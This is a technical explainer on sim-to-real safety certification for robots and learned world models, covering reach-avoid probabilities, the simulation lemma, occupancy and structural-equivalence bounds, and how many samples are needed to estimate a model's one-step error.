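# Transferring safety guarantees from simulators and learned world models to real environments

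## What a certified safety probability says, and about which system

Engineers can check whether a robot or other automated system behaves safely by testing it, or by writing down a mathematical model of its surroundings and proving something about how it behaves there. Such a proof often yields a number, such as a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot reaches its destination without hitting anything. That probability applies to the model and may not hold for the real robot. Research on transferring safety guarantees from simulation to reality ("sim-to-real") looks for ways to establish whether it does.

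Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that a control rule can satisfy its safety constraint in simulation and violate it in production, which is most dangerous where safety has to hold on first contact. For robotic manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists sensing noise, contact physics, actuator limits and object variation among the differences that can invalidate a safety claim. A robot may keep succeeding at its task on the hardware even though the underlying safety assumption no longer holds.

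### The model, the policy and the number

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (such as a robot's position and speed), a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that selects an action based on what the agent observes. Once the policy is fixed, it determines the action in each state, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities P(s′ | s) of the next state s′.

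Given a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states, the reach-avoid probability is the probability that a run reaches the goal set before entering the unsafe set, within H steps if there is a time limit. The probability of staying safe for H steps is the special case without a goal.

At each step, a robot in a corridor reaches its goal with probability 0.099, crashes with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays in the corridor and tries again. Both the goal and the crash are final. This is the three-state example from *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026), with its one free parameter set to 0.01.

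A backward recursion computes the reach-avoid probability. Write V(k, s) for its value in state s with k steps left. V is 1 in the goal set and 0 in the unsafe set, whatever k is, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere outside the goal. In all remaining cases it is the average over next states:

V(k, s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · V(k − 1, s′)

For the robot in the corridor this becomes V(k) = 0.099 + 0.9 · V(k − 1), because the goal contributes 0.099 × 1, the crash contributes 0.001 × 0, and staying put leaves the robot with one fewer step remaining. So V(1) = 0.099, V(2) = 0.1881, and V(H) = 0.99 · (1 − 0.9^H). Without a time limit, the value converges to the solution of V = 0.099 + 0.9V, which is 0.99.

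| Steps allowed | Reached the goal | Crashed | Still in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.645 | 0.007 | 0.349 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| no limit | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 |

The difference of half a percentage point between 0.985 and 0.99 comes almost entirely from robots that are still under way after 50 steps, rather than from crashes. A lower reach-avoid probability therefore does not always mean greater danger.

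*Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (Haesaert, Babuska and Abate, 2014) gives the same kind of recursion for continuous states, with an integral in place of the sum. The integral seldom has an exact solution, so a verifier for a real-valued position or speed has to approximate it, and the certificate must also include the approximation error.

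The probability of a crash also depends on whether the policy has memory. Omidi and colleagues also let their agent wait in the corridor, which is safe. A memoryless policy that moves with the same nonzero probability at every step still eventually crashes with probability 0.01, because waiting reduces the per-step probabilities of crashing and arriving in the same proportion. If the specification allows an eventual crash probability of only 0.0099, the only memoryless policy that complies is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal. But a robot can comply and still usually arrive if it chooses at random once, at the start, and remembers the choice. If it sets off with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays put for good, it crashes with probability 0.0099 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9801.

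### Which system the proof covers

In this literature, "the system" can mean at least four things. The first is the set of design equations an engineer writes down. The second is the simulator, a program built from equations, rules, recorded data or learned parts. The third is a learned world model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action, and may do so only in a compact internal code that no one can read directly. The fourth is the real system in which the policy will act, whose exact dynamics nobody knows.

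*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the differences matter for assurance. A physics simulator may come with explicit conditions of validity, whereas a learned simulator rests on assumptions about its training data and how well it generalises beyond them. An engineer can check a claim such as "valid for dry floors below two metres per second", but it is much harder to tell where a neural network's training data stop being a reliable guide. The paper also distinguishes the digital twin, a model tied to one particular machine and updated to match it.

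A safety proof applies only to the system that was verified. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) is an early, clear example. It trains neural-network policies for two standard simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a moving cart. It also adds a fault that makes the controller execute an action twice with probability 0.2. The method divides the state space into boxes and keeps splitting each box until the network provably picks the same action throughout it. Interval arithmetic then gives a new box that contains every state the system could reach from it in one step. The boxes form a finite MDP, and the highest failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the failure probability from any state in the starting box.

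This worked for horizons of 7 steps, with up to roughly 225,000 states for the pendulum and computing times of 50 and 30 minutes for the two tasks. The bound is rigorous, but it applies only to a deterministic environment model "which we assume to be known" and a fault rate that the experimenters set themselves. The experiments used neither hardware nor a second simulator as the real system. With a fault rate of 0.2, about 79% of seven-step runs contain at least one repeated action; at 0.25, 87% would, and the certificate for 0.2 would no longer apply.

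A certified probability can be far too high when the checked model is slightly wrong. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in which a drone had to reach a target through turbulence whose distribution the verifier did not know. One version of the method estimated the transition probabilities of an MDP from samples of the noise and treated the estimates as exact. The certified reach-avoid probability was then far above what the resulting controller achieved in 10,000 simulated flights. A version that allowed for estimation error did not overstate the probability. The "real" drone was itself a simulation of the dynamical equations, so the guarantee failed to transfer even from one model to another. Overestimates can be expected more generally because, as Wang and colleagues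 mention, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes abstract guarantees from operational ones. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and any data that went into it. An operational guarantee is a falsifiable statement about a deployed system in its environment. The operational guarantee follows from the abstract one if the assumptions connecting them are true of this particular model and real system. If those assumptions are false, the proof is still correct for the model, but it doesn't establish anything about the deployed system.

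They also counted 423 assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception.

Li and colleagues suspect that many verification analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate.

The same dependence appears in proposals for much larger systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines its guarantee relative to a world model, which must cover every future effect relevant to safety and err on the side of caution where feasible. It ranks world models, with a trained black-box simulator near the bottom and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws near the top. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes formal verification as providing a 100% guarantee "given specified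 assumptions". For physical systems, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) identifies the remaining question as "did we build the right model?" and starts from the premise that models of physics necessarily deviate from reality.

### The inequality that every method is after

Suppose the real corridor has a slightly slippery floor. The robot there crashes with probability 0.002 per step and reaches the goal with probability 0.098. Its reach-avoid probability without a time limit is 0.098 / 0.1 = 0.98, and a certificate of 0.99 is false of it. To carry the certificate over, one needs an inequality of this form:

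real probability ≥ model probability − gap

With a gap of 0.01, the inequality holds for the slippery corridor, but that value is hard to justify without knowing the real crash rate.

The simulation lemma bounds the gap using the model's single-step error. Another approach is to verify the policy against a set of candidate models, such as an interval MDP, in which each transition probability may lie anywhere within an interval. If the real system belongs to the set, the lowest safety probability across the set is a valid lower bound for it, so there is no gap to subtract. A third approach pairs states of the model with states of the real system and proves that paired states stay close from step to step. Finally, one can run the real system and measure the gap, for instance with conformal prediction, which uses errors on past runs to bound the error on a new one.

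Some methods assume a value for the sim-to-real gap. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe one by Vincent and colleagues whose bound is valid only if the assumed value is right. They contrast it with SureSim, which estimates the correction from matched trials. In a matched trial, a robot moves the same red box from the same starting pose, once in simulation and once in reality. Matched trials are better evidence, but they take robot time, and sometimes no reliable match exists.

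Closeness between two systems can also be measured in different ways. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) surveys guarantees that link a system to a simplified version of it. Some bound the gap itself, the difference between the two systems' probabilities of meeting a specification, or show that the simplified system's probability is a lower bound on the original's. Others bound how far the two trajectories drift apart, either on average or with a stated probability. A trajectory bound applies to many specifications at once, but someone still has to convert a distance into a probability of crashing, typically by requiring a safety margin at least as wide as the drift. In most of this work the "original" system is also a set of equations, so extending the guarantee to the physical machine takes a further step.

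### Certain, confident or average

Two certificates can both carry the number 0.985 and promise quite different things.

Bacci and Parker prove a worst-case bound on the probability of failure. The bound holds with certainty for every starting state in the box, provided that the proof's assumptions are exactly true, which is easy to ensure for equations but hard for a real floor.

When a safety proof relies on data instead of known dynamics, an unrepresentative sample can make the certificate wrong. Haesaert and colleagues contrast approximation methods that partition the state space, whose error bounds always hold, with their own sampling method, whose bounds are generally tighter but hold only with a chosen confidence. A certificate of 0.985 at 95% confidence therefore contains two probabilities. The first is the certified probability that a run of the robot is safe, and the second is the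 confidence that the sampled data produced a correct certificate. Up to one data set in twenty may produce a wrong certificate, and the confidence level doesn't limit how wrong it is. A bound that depends on sampled data can still cover every state. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the mismatch between two systems over the entire state space, with a stated probability that the bound is correct.

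Chen and Weng instead certify the mean result over the conditions in which a robot is tested, such as object poses or floor friction. Even this takes many trials if all of them are real. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that they use as a baseline, gives a margin of √(ln(2/α) / 2t) after t trials at confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, the margin is about ±0.25 after 30 trials, and reducing it to ±0.01 takes about 18,400. The mean also doesn't show how the risk is spread across conditions, which matters to someone who will use the robot on only one floor. A robot that always succeeds on 98.5% of floors and always crashes on the others has the same average as one with a 1.5% risk of crashing on every floor.

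### Two distances between distributions

Bounding a gap requires a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a robot told to drive forward stops at either mark A or mark B. In the model, it stops at A with probability 0.9 and at B with probability 0.1. In reality, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here the probability of "stops at A" differs by 0.1, and so does the probability of "stops at B", so the distance is 0.1. Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.1 + 0.1) / 2, gives the same answer.

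The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, 0.1 of the mass has to move from A to B. If A and B are 2 cm apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 cm; if they are 3 m apart, it is 30 cm. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases.

Now suppose the simulated robot always stops at exactly 1.00 m and the real robot always stops at 1.01 m. The Wasserstein distance is 1 cm, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two distributions have no outcome in common. Total variation can therefore be large even when the simulator is only slightly wrong, but a small total variation distance limits the error in the probability of every event, including a crash. A small Wasserstein distance alone does not, because a difference of 1 cm may determine whether the robot scrapes the wall.

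The one-step error ε is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's and the real system's next-state distributions. For the slippery corridor, ε is 0.001 because 0.001 of the probability in each step has moved from the goal to the crash. The reach-avoid probability fell by ten times that amount, from 0.99 to 0.98.

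## How one-step model errors add up over a run

We can calculate the drop from 0.99 to 0.98 exactly if we know both corridors. But an engineer usually knows only the model and, at best, an upper bound ε on its one-step error, and must work out from these how far the real probability could be below the certified one.

The same policy runs in the model and the real system. As before, P(s′ | s) denotes the model's transition probabilities, and Q(s′ | s) denotes those of the real system. This also covers policies with memory, as long as the state includes that memory.

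### How much of the two distributions still overlaps

The overlap of two distributions is the probability they have in common, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome. The robot that stops at mark A or mark B stops at A with probability 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in reality, and at B with probability 0.1 in the model and 0.2 in reality, so the overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The overlap is always 1 minus the total variation distance, which here is 0.1.

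Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow this overlap from step to step. Let p(t, s) and q(t, s) be the probabilities that the model and the real system are in state s after t steps, and let m(t, s) be the smaller of the two. One step later, the model is in s′ with probability

p(t + 1, s′) = Σ p(t, s) · P(s′ | s) ≥ Σ m(t, s) · min(P(s′ | s), Q(s′ | s))

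where the sums run over s. The right-hand side is a lower bound on q(t + 1, s′) for the same reason, so it is also a lower bound on m(t + 1, s′). Now add up over all s′. In each state s, the minima of P and Q add up to at least 1 − ε, because that sum is the overlap of the two next-state distributions. Hence

overlap after t + 1 steps ≥ (1 − ε) · overlap after t steps

Both systems start in the same state, where the overlap is 1, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)^t.

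To apply this to a reach-avoid probability, treat the goal and the unsafe set as final, so that a run that enters either one stays there. A run has then reached the goal safely within H steps exactly if it is in the goal set after step H. That is a single event, and the total variation distance limits how much its probability can differ:

|model probability − real probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H

| One-step error ε | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
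|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.395 | 0.634 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. If its model has a one-step error of 0.001, a certified probability of 0.985 over that time guarantees only about 0.35 in the real environment. Keeping the gap to 0.01 requires a one-step error of about 0.00001.

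Bian and Abate had already proved the same bound in formal verification, in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017). Their bound applies to the whole sequence of labels that a run produces, not only to its final state, so it covers any requirement on the first H steps, such as visiting the charger before the loading bay. They also interpret the bound as a limit on how well an observer can tell the model from the real system. If a fair coin decides which one the observer watches and ε = 0.001, even the best possible observer guesses right with probability at most 0.548 after 100 steps and 0.816 after 1,000.

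Many papers use the simpler bound H · ε, which adds ε at every step. For example, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it, capped at 1, for world models that predict how a machine-learning program will run. This bound is looser because it counts probability that has already diverged as if it could diverge again. With ε = 0.01, it reaches 1 at 100 steps, where the overlap argument gives 0.634. When the gap is small, the two bounds are nearly equal (0.01 against 0.00995), so the sharper formula mostly improves certificates that model error has already made too weak to be useful.

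### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It concerns a policy's value, the expected sum of its rewards after multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

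The lemma usually expresses the transition error as an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two next-state distributions. This is twice the total variation distance, so an L1 error of 0.01 corresponds to ε = 0.005. Lobel and Parr mention that Kearns and Singh originally limited the error in each individual transition probability, and that later work limited the error in the whole distribution instead. The difference matters in large models because many small errors in individual probabilities can add up to a large L1 error.

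If the rewards are known exactly and e stands for the L1 error, the standard form of the lemma is

|model value − real value| ≤ γ · e / (2 · (1 − γ)²)

The proof compares the two values one step at a time. Misplacing e/2 of the next state's probability can cost at most the largest possible value, 1 / (1 − γ), and the same loss can recur at every later step with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γ. Adding up these losses contributes the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ). But the sum can misplace more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr avoid this by using the overlap instead, and for exact rewards their bound is

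|model value − real value| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ · (1 − e/2))

For γ = 0.99, where the maximum value is 100, the two bounds compare as follows.

| L1 error | One-step error ε | Standard lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The standard lemma becomes vacuous at an L1 error of about 0.02, where its bound reaches 100, the most that two values between 0 and 100 can differ. Lobel and Parr's bound never becomes entirely vacuous, but a guarantee of at least 16.8 out of 100 is little help in deciding whether a robot is safe.

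In *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain that some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because the standard bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ). The reach-avoid gap grows only linearly at first. The two results are consistent because a reward can arrive at every step, so the maximum value grows with the horizon, whereas a probability never exceeds 1. Relative to the maximum value, the standard bound is also linear in the effective horizon.

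In a finite-horizon example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each of 50 steps at which it is still safe, and ε is 0.01. By the older argument, the expected number of safe steps could be up to 12.25 lower in reality than in the model, and by Lobel and Parr's it could be up to 10.5 lower.

These bounds compare one policy in two systems, which is the comparison required for a safety certificate. The bound doubles when it measures how far the best policy in the model falls short of the best policy for the real system, because the model may overestimate the first policy's performance and underestimate the second's.

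### A safety problem that attains the bound

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that their bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. The first state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the second gives 0. In one system, each state always transitions to itself. The other system differs only in that the first state moves to the second with probability ε = e/2 at each step. The values of the first state in the two systems are 1 / (1 − γ) and 1 / (1 − γ · (1 − ε)), respectively, and the difference between them equals the bound.

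The example uses rewards, but it becomes a safety problem if we call the first state safe and the second unsafe. If the model leaves out the leak, a verifier can prove that the modeled robot stays safe for H steps with probability 1. The real robot stays safe for H steps with probability (1 − ε)^H. The gap is 1 − (1 − ε)^H, so the undiscounted bound is exact here as well. If ε = 0.001, the model is wrong by only 0.001 per step, but the real robot has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps.

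A better guarantee therefore has to use something besides ε and H. It could use the fact that, in the corridor, errors in the model can no longer affect a robot that has arrived or crashed.

### Counting only the steps that matter

Let V(k, s) be the reach-avoid probability in the model with k steps left, as before, and W(k, s) the corresponding probability in the real system. By the backward recursion,

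V(k, s) − W(k, s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · V(k − 1, s′) − Σ Q(s′ | s) · W(k − 1, s′)

Adding and subtracting Σ P(s′ | s) · W(k − 1, s′) splits the difference into two parts:

V(k, s) − W(k, s) = Σ [P(s′ | s) − Q(s′ | s)] · W(k − 1, s′) + Σ P(s′ | s) · [V(k − 1, s′) − W(k − 1, s′)]

The first sum is the damage from the model's error at this step. The second is the same gap with one step fewer left, averaged over the states to which the model moves. Applying the formula to that remaining gap, and repeating until no steps are left, gives an exact identity for a run from s₀:

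V(H, s₀) − W(H, s₀) = Σ over t from 0 to H − 1 of E[ Σ (P(s′ | s_t) − Q(s′ | s_t)) · W(H − t − 1, s′) ]

The expectation E is over the states s_t that the policy visits in the model. The sum is telescoping, meaning that its intermediate terms cancel and leave only the first and the last. Adding and subtracting Σ Q(s′ | s) · V(k − 1, s′) instead gives a symmetric result, in which the expectation is over runs of the real system and the model's probabilities V replace W.

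The mirror image shows why two errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. Take the corridor robot without a time limit, whose model has V = 1 at the goal, 0 after a crash and 0.99 in the corridor. Suppose that in reality a probability of 0.01 moves from the goal to staying put at each step. Each unit of probability moved lowers the value by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the real robot spends 1 / 0.09 ≈ 11.1 steps in the corridor on average, so the gap is 11.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011. If the same 0.01 moves from the goal to the crash instead, each unit lowers the value by 1 and the average time in the corridor stays at 10 steps. The gap is then 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1, which is ninety times larger for the same one-step error.

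Someone who knows only the size of the error, and not its direction, has to assume the worst. W lies between 0 and 1, so the inner sum in the identity is at most the total variation distance between P and Q. After the run has ended, the inner sum is 0. This gives the occupancy bound:

V(H, s₀) − W(H, s₀) ≤ ε · (expected number of steps before the run ends, up to H)

The verifier can compute this expected number from the model alone. For the corridor robot with H = 50, it is (1 − 0.9^50) / 0.1 ≈ 9.95. With ε = 0.01, the certificate of 0.985 shrinks as follows.

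| Bound | Largest possible gap | Guaranteed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| H · ε | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| 1 − (1 − ε)^H | 0.395 | 0.590 |
| ε · expected steps | 0.099 | 0.885 |

The overlap bound is so loose because it allows for an error at all 50 steps, even though the robot is in the corridor for only about ten of them on average. For the other forty or so, it has already arrived or crashed, so errors in the floor model can't change the outcome.

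The lower bound of 0.885 cannot be improved in this example either, because a real robot within the error limit of 0.01 can match it. If the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.089 per step and crashes with probability 0.011, the one-step error is 0.01 and the probability of arriving within 50 steps is 0.89 × (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 0.885. Its crash probability per step is then eleven times the model's 0.001. The error limit permits this because it is ten times the model's crash probability.

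When the task is to stay safe, the occupancy bound loses its advantage because safe runs do not end early. For example, suppose a robot must survive 50 steps and crashes with probability 0.001 per step in the model. In the model, it survives with probability 0.951 and its run lasts 48.8 steps on average. With ε = 0.01, the occupancy bound therefore allows a gap of 0.488, while the overlap bound allows only 0.395. If the real crash probability were 0.011 per step, the chance of survival would fall to 0.575, a gap of 0.376, so the overlap bound is also close to the actual gap. Since both bounds are valid, a verifier can always use the smaller one.

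### Errors that differ from state to state

The identity also allows a separate error ε(s) for each state. The gap is then at most the sum, over all states, of ε(s) times the expected number of visits to s. Suppose a model is exact except on a wet patch, where its error is 0.05, and one run in ten crosses the patch in a single step. The gap is at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Applying the worst-case error of 0.05 to all 50 steps would give a bound of 0.92.

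Luo and colleagues list the simulation lemma's reliance on worst-case error as a weakness, since a small error over every state and action is hard to achieve and to check. Weighting errors by occupancy eases this, but the weights depend on the policy. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, bound how far a policy trained in a world model falls short of the best policy for the real environment. Their bound uses the total variation error averaged over the states and actions that each of these two policies visits inside the learned model. It includes the best policy because a model that is accurate wherever the trained policy goes could still underestimate a better policy's return.

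*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses the reverse form, with occupancy in the real system. It addresses policies that exploit the simulator, which can arise because a learning algorithm searching for high reward may steer the policy towards states where the model is too optimistic. A world model that is very accurate on average over its training data can therefore still give a badly wrong value for the resulting policy. The theory handles this with a coverage constant κ, which caps the ratio of how often any policy of interest visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The average error on the data, multiplied by κ, then limits the gap. If a policy visits states that are absent from the data, no finite κ exists and the theory gives no guarantee.

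Another version, which Luo and colleagues call Simulation Lemma II, requires the policy to choose actions much as the data-collecting policy did. It measures both the model's error and the difference between the policies by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows quickly when one distribution gives very little probability to something that the other makes likely. With γ = 0.99, the bound is vacuous once the average divergence between model and reality exceeds about 0.00005, even if the policies are identical. With a perfect model, it is vacuous once the divergence between the policies exceeds about 0.0000125 in some state. The lemma gives a reason to keep a policy close to the one that collected the data, but it can hardly certify a policy that has learned to act differently.

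### Guarantees without a time limit

Some safety claims have no time horizon, such as that the robot never crashes or that it eventually arrives. In the two-state example, a model without a leak gives a probability of 1 of staying safe for ever. If the real system has any leak ε > 0, its probability of staying safe for H steps is (1 − ε)^H, which tends to 0 as H grows, so its true probability of staying safe for ever is 0. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives a family of Markov chains in which the difference in transition probabilities shrinks to 0 while the difference in value remains 1.

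For most machines, the drop from 1 to 0 in the probability of never crashing is less serious than it sounds. With a leak of one in a billion per step, a robot that acts ten times a second has an even chance of running for a little over two years without a crash. Its risk of crashing in a single day is below 0.1%. Small errors therefore barely affect a guarantee that covers only 24 hours.

The lack of a finite horizon is a fundamental obstacle for learning algorithms. A standard goal is for an algorithm to be probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that it finds a nearly optimal policy with a chosen confidence. In the strict form, the number of samples it needs may not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no algorithm achieves this for safety specifications. However many crash-free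 steps an algorithm has observed, the chance of a crash at each step may be too small to have shown up but still large enough to make a crash near certain over an unlimited run. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) extends the result to linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid A" or "eventually reach B". It shows that only requirements that a finite number of steps can settle are PAC-learnable.

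Extra knowledge about the system can restore a guarantee. In the simplest case, every run of the model eventually reaches the goal or crashes, and the expected number of steps until then is finite. The occupancy bound then holds even without a time limit. In the corridor, the expected number of steps is 10, so with ε = 0.01 a certificate of 0.99 becomes 0.89. The bound 1 − (1 − ε)^H, by contrast, tends to 1 as H grows, so it guarantees nothing without a time limit. The two-state model doesn't qualify for the occupancy result because its runs never end.

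It can also be enough to know which transitions are impossible. Chatterjee calls two systems structurally equivalent if exactly the same transitions have nonzero probability in both. For such systems, he proves that the difference in value goes to 0 with the error, and he bounds it by

(1 + ε/η)^(2n) − 1, which is about 2nε/η when ε is small

Here n is the number of states and η is the smallest nonzero transition probability in either system. His ε limits the error in each transition probability. That error never exceeds the total variation distance, so the bound also holds for ε as used here.

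Chatterjee's bound does not depend on the horizon, which is an advantage for slow processes. For example, suppose a robot starts in the middle of a line of 201 positions, with the goal at one end and a cliff at the other. In the model, it moves left or right with equal probability, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.5, and a run takes 10,000 steps on average. In reality, it steps towards the cliff with probability 0.50001. This lowers its probability of reaching the goal by 0.001. The occupancy bound allows a difference of 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1, while Chatterjee's allows about 0.008.

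Rare events have the opposite effect, because η is in the denominator. A crash probability of 0.001 makes η at most 0.001. For the three-state corridor with η = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, Chatterjee's bound is 1.1^6 − 1 ≈ 0.77, while the occupancy bound is 0.001. With 1,000 states and the same η, reducing Chatterjee's bound to 0.01 would require an ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Chatterjee argues that structural equivalence is often realistic, because designers know which variables a system can update in a given state even if they have to estimate the probabilities. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) also describes a model's structure as often known when its probabilities are only approximate. This is plausible for a communication protocol or a piece of software. For a robot on a real floor, it is usually disputed whether the transition from "safe" to "crashed" has probability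 zero. And if the model gives a crash at least some fixed positive probability from every state, its own probability of staying safe forever is already 0, so structural equivalence transfers no useful guarantee.

Learning algorithms for unlimited horizons rely on similar knowledge. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), one earlier method requires knowing which transitions can occur, and two others require the smallest nonzero transition probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) adds that such guarantees also depend on expected distance and on mixing time, which is roughly how long a system's starting state continues to affect its behavior. The paper's own algorithm refines its parameter estimates in stages and guarantees an optimal policy only in the limit.

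Discounting removes the difficulty by changing the objective so that late failures hardly count. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that PAC learning is possible for a discounted version of temporal logic without any prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. A robot that acts ten times a second reaches step 500 after 50 seconds.

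## Estimating the one-step error from data

The bounds so far take ε as given. An engineer with a real robot has only a record of the robot's behavior and must use that record to derive a value of ε that holds with a stated confidence.

### Counting transitions

With finitely many states, the simplest model comes from counting. If the robot took an action n times in state s and ended up in s′ on c of those occasions, the model sets P(s′ | s) = c/n. An inequality that Tsachy Weissman and co-authors published in 2003 limits how far this estimate is likely to be from the real distribution Q. With k possible next states,

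probability that the L1 distance between P and Q is at least x ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−n · x² / 2)

An L1 distance of x is a total variation distance of x/2, so some set of next states has an estimated probability x/2 above its true probability. For any one set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess this large to exp(−n · x² / 2). There are 2^k sets of next states, but the empty set and the full set have no estimation error, so summing the bound over the rest gives the factor 2^k − 2.

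To get a confidence of 1 − δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = 2 · ln((2^k − 2) / δ) / x²

For 10 possible next states, a confidence of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, x is 0.02 and n is 2 × 11.53 / 0.0004, or about 58,000.

| One-step error ε | Samples for one state and action | Time at ten samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 1.6 hours |
| 0.001 | 5.8 million | 6.7 days |
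| 0.0001 | 580 million | 1.8 years |
| 0.00001 | 58 billion | 183 years |

The last row is the accuracy that the overlap bound needs to keep the gap at 0.01 over 1,000 steps.

These figures cover a single state and action. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state needs one estimate per state, so with 1,000 states, all 1,000 estimates have to be right at once. If each estimate is allowed a failure probability of 0.01 / 1,000, the requirement for ε = 0.01 rises to 92,000 samples per state, or 92 million in total.

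A sharper inequality would not help much. With ten equally likely next states, the average total variation error of the counting estimate after n samples is about 1.2 / √n, so even the average takes about 14,000 samples to fall to 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

### Continuous states

When positions and speeds are real numbers, no amount of data can bound the total variation distance between simulator and reality without further assumptions. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot stops at a uniformly random point on a one-metre strip. If this is exactly right, the distance is 0. If the robot instead stops only at one of a billion points scattered at random over the strip, the distance is 1, because a billion points have zero total length. But 1,000 observed stops look the same in both cases unless two of them coincide exactly, which has a probability of about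 0.0005 in the second case. More points would make this probability smaller, so for any number of samples there is a possible reality for which the estimator fails.

Real noise is unlikely to behave like this, but a method that claims to bound ε has to rule it out by assumption, usually by requiring the probability density to vary smoothly. An engineer can then divide the space into cells and count the samples in each. Six variables with 20 intervals each give 64 million cells, and Weissman's inequality requires about 220 billion samples per state and action to reach ε = 0.01. The robot also never returns to exactly the same state, so the engineer has to pool samples from neighboring states and assume that the dynamics change smoothly between them.

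A stronger assumption makes the one-step error much easier to estimate. If the noise in one variable is Gaussian with a known standard deviation, ε = 0.01 corresponds to an error in the mean of 0.025 standard deviations. About 10,600 samples give that precision at 99% confidence, but the resulting ε holds only if the noise is Gaussian.

### Errors that more data do not remove

The samples must also come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Suppose the corridor robot crashes with probability 0.001 per step on a dry floor and 0.011 on a damp one. Its sensors can't detect the damp, but the technicians can, and they ran the robot only on dry days. Their logs give a crash probability of 0.001 per step, and more logs from dry days would only make that estimate look more certain. If one day in five is damp once the robot is in service, the average crash probability per step is 0.003.

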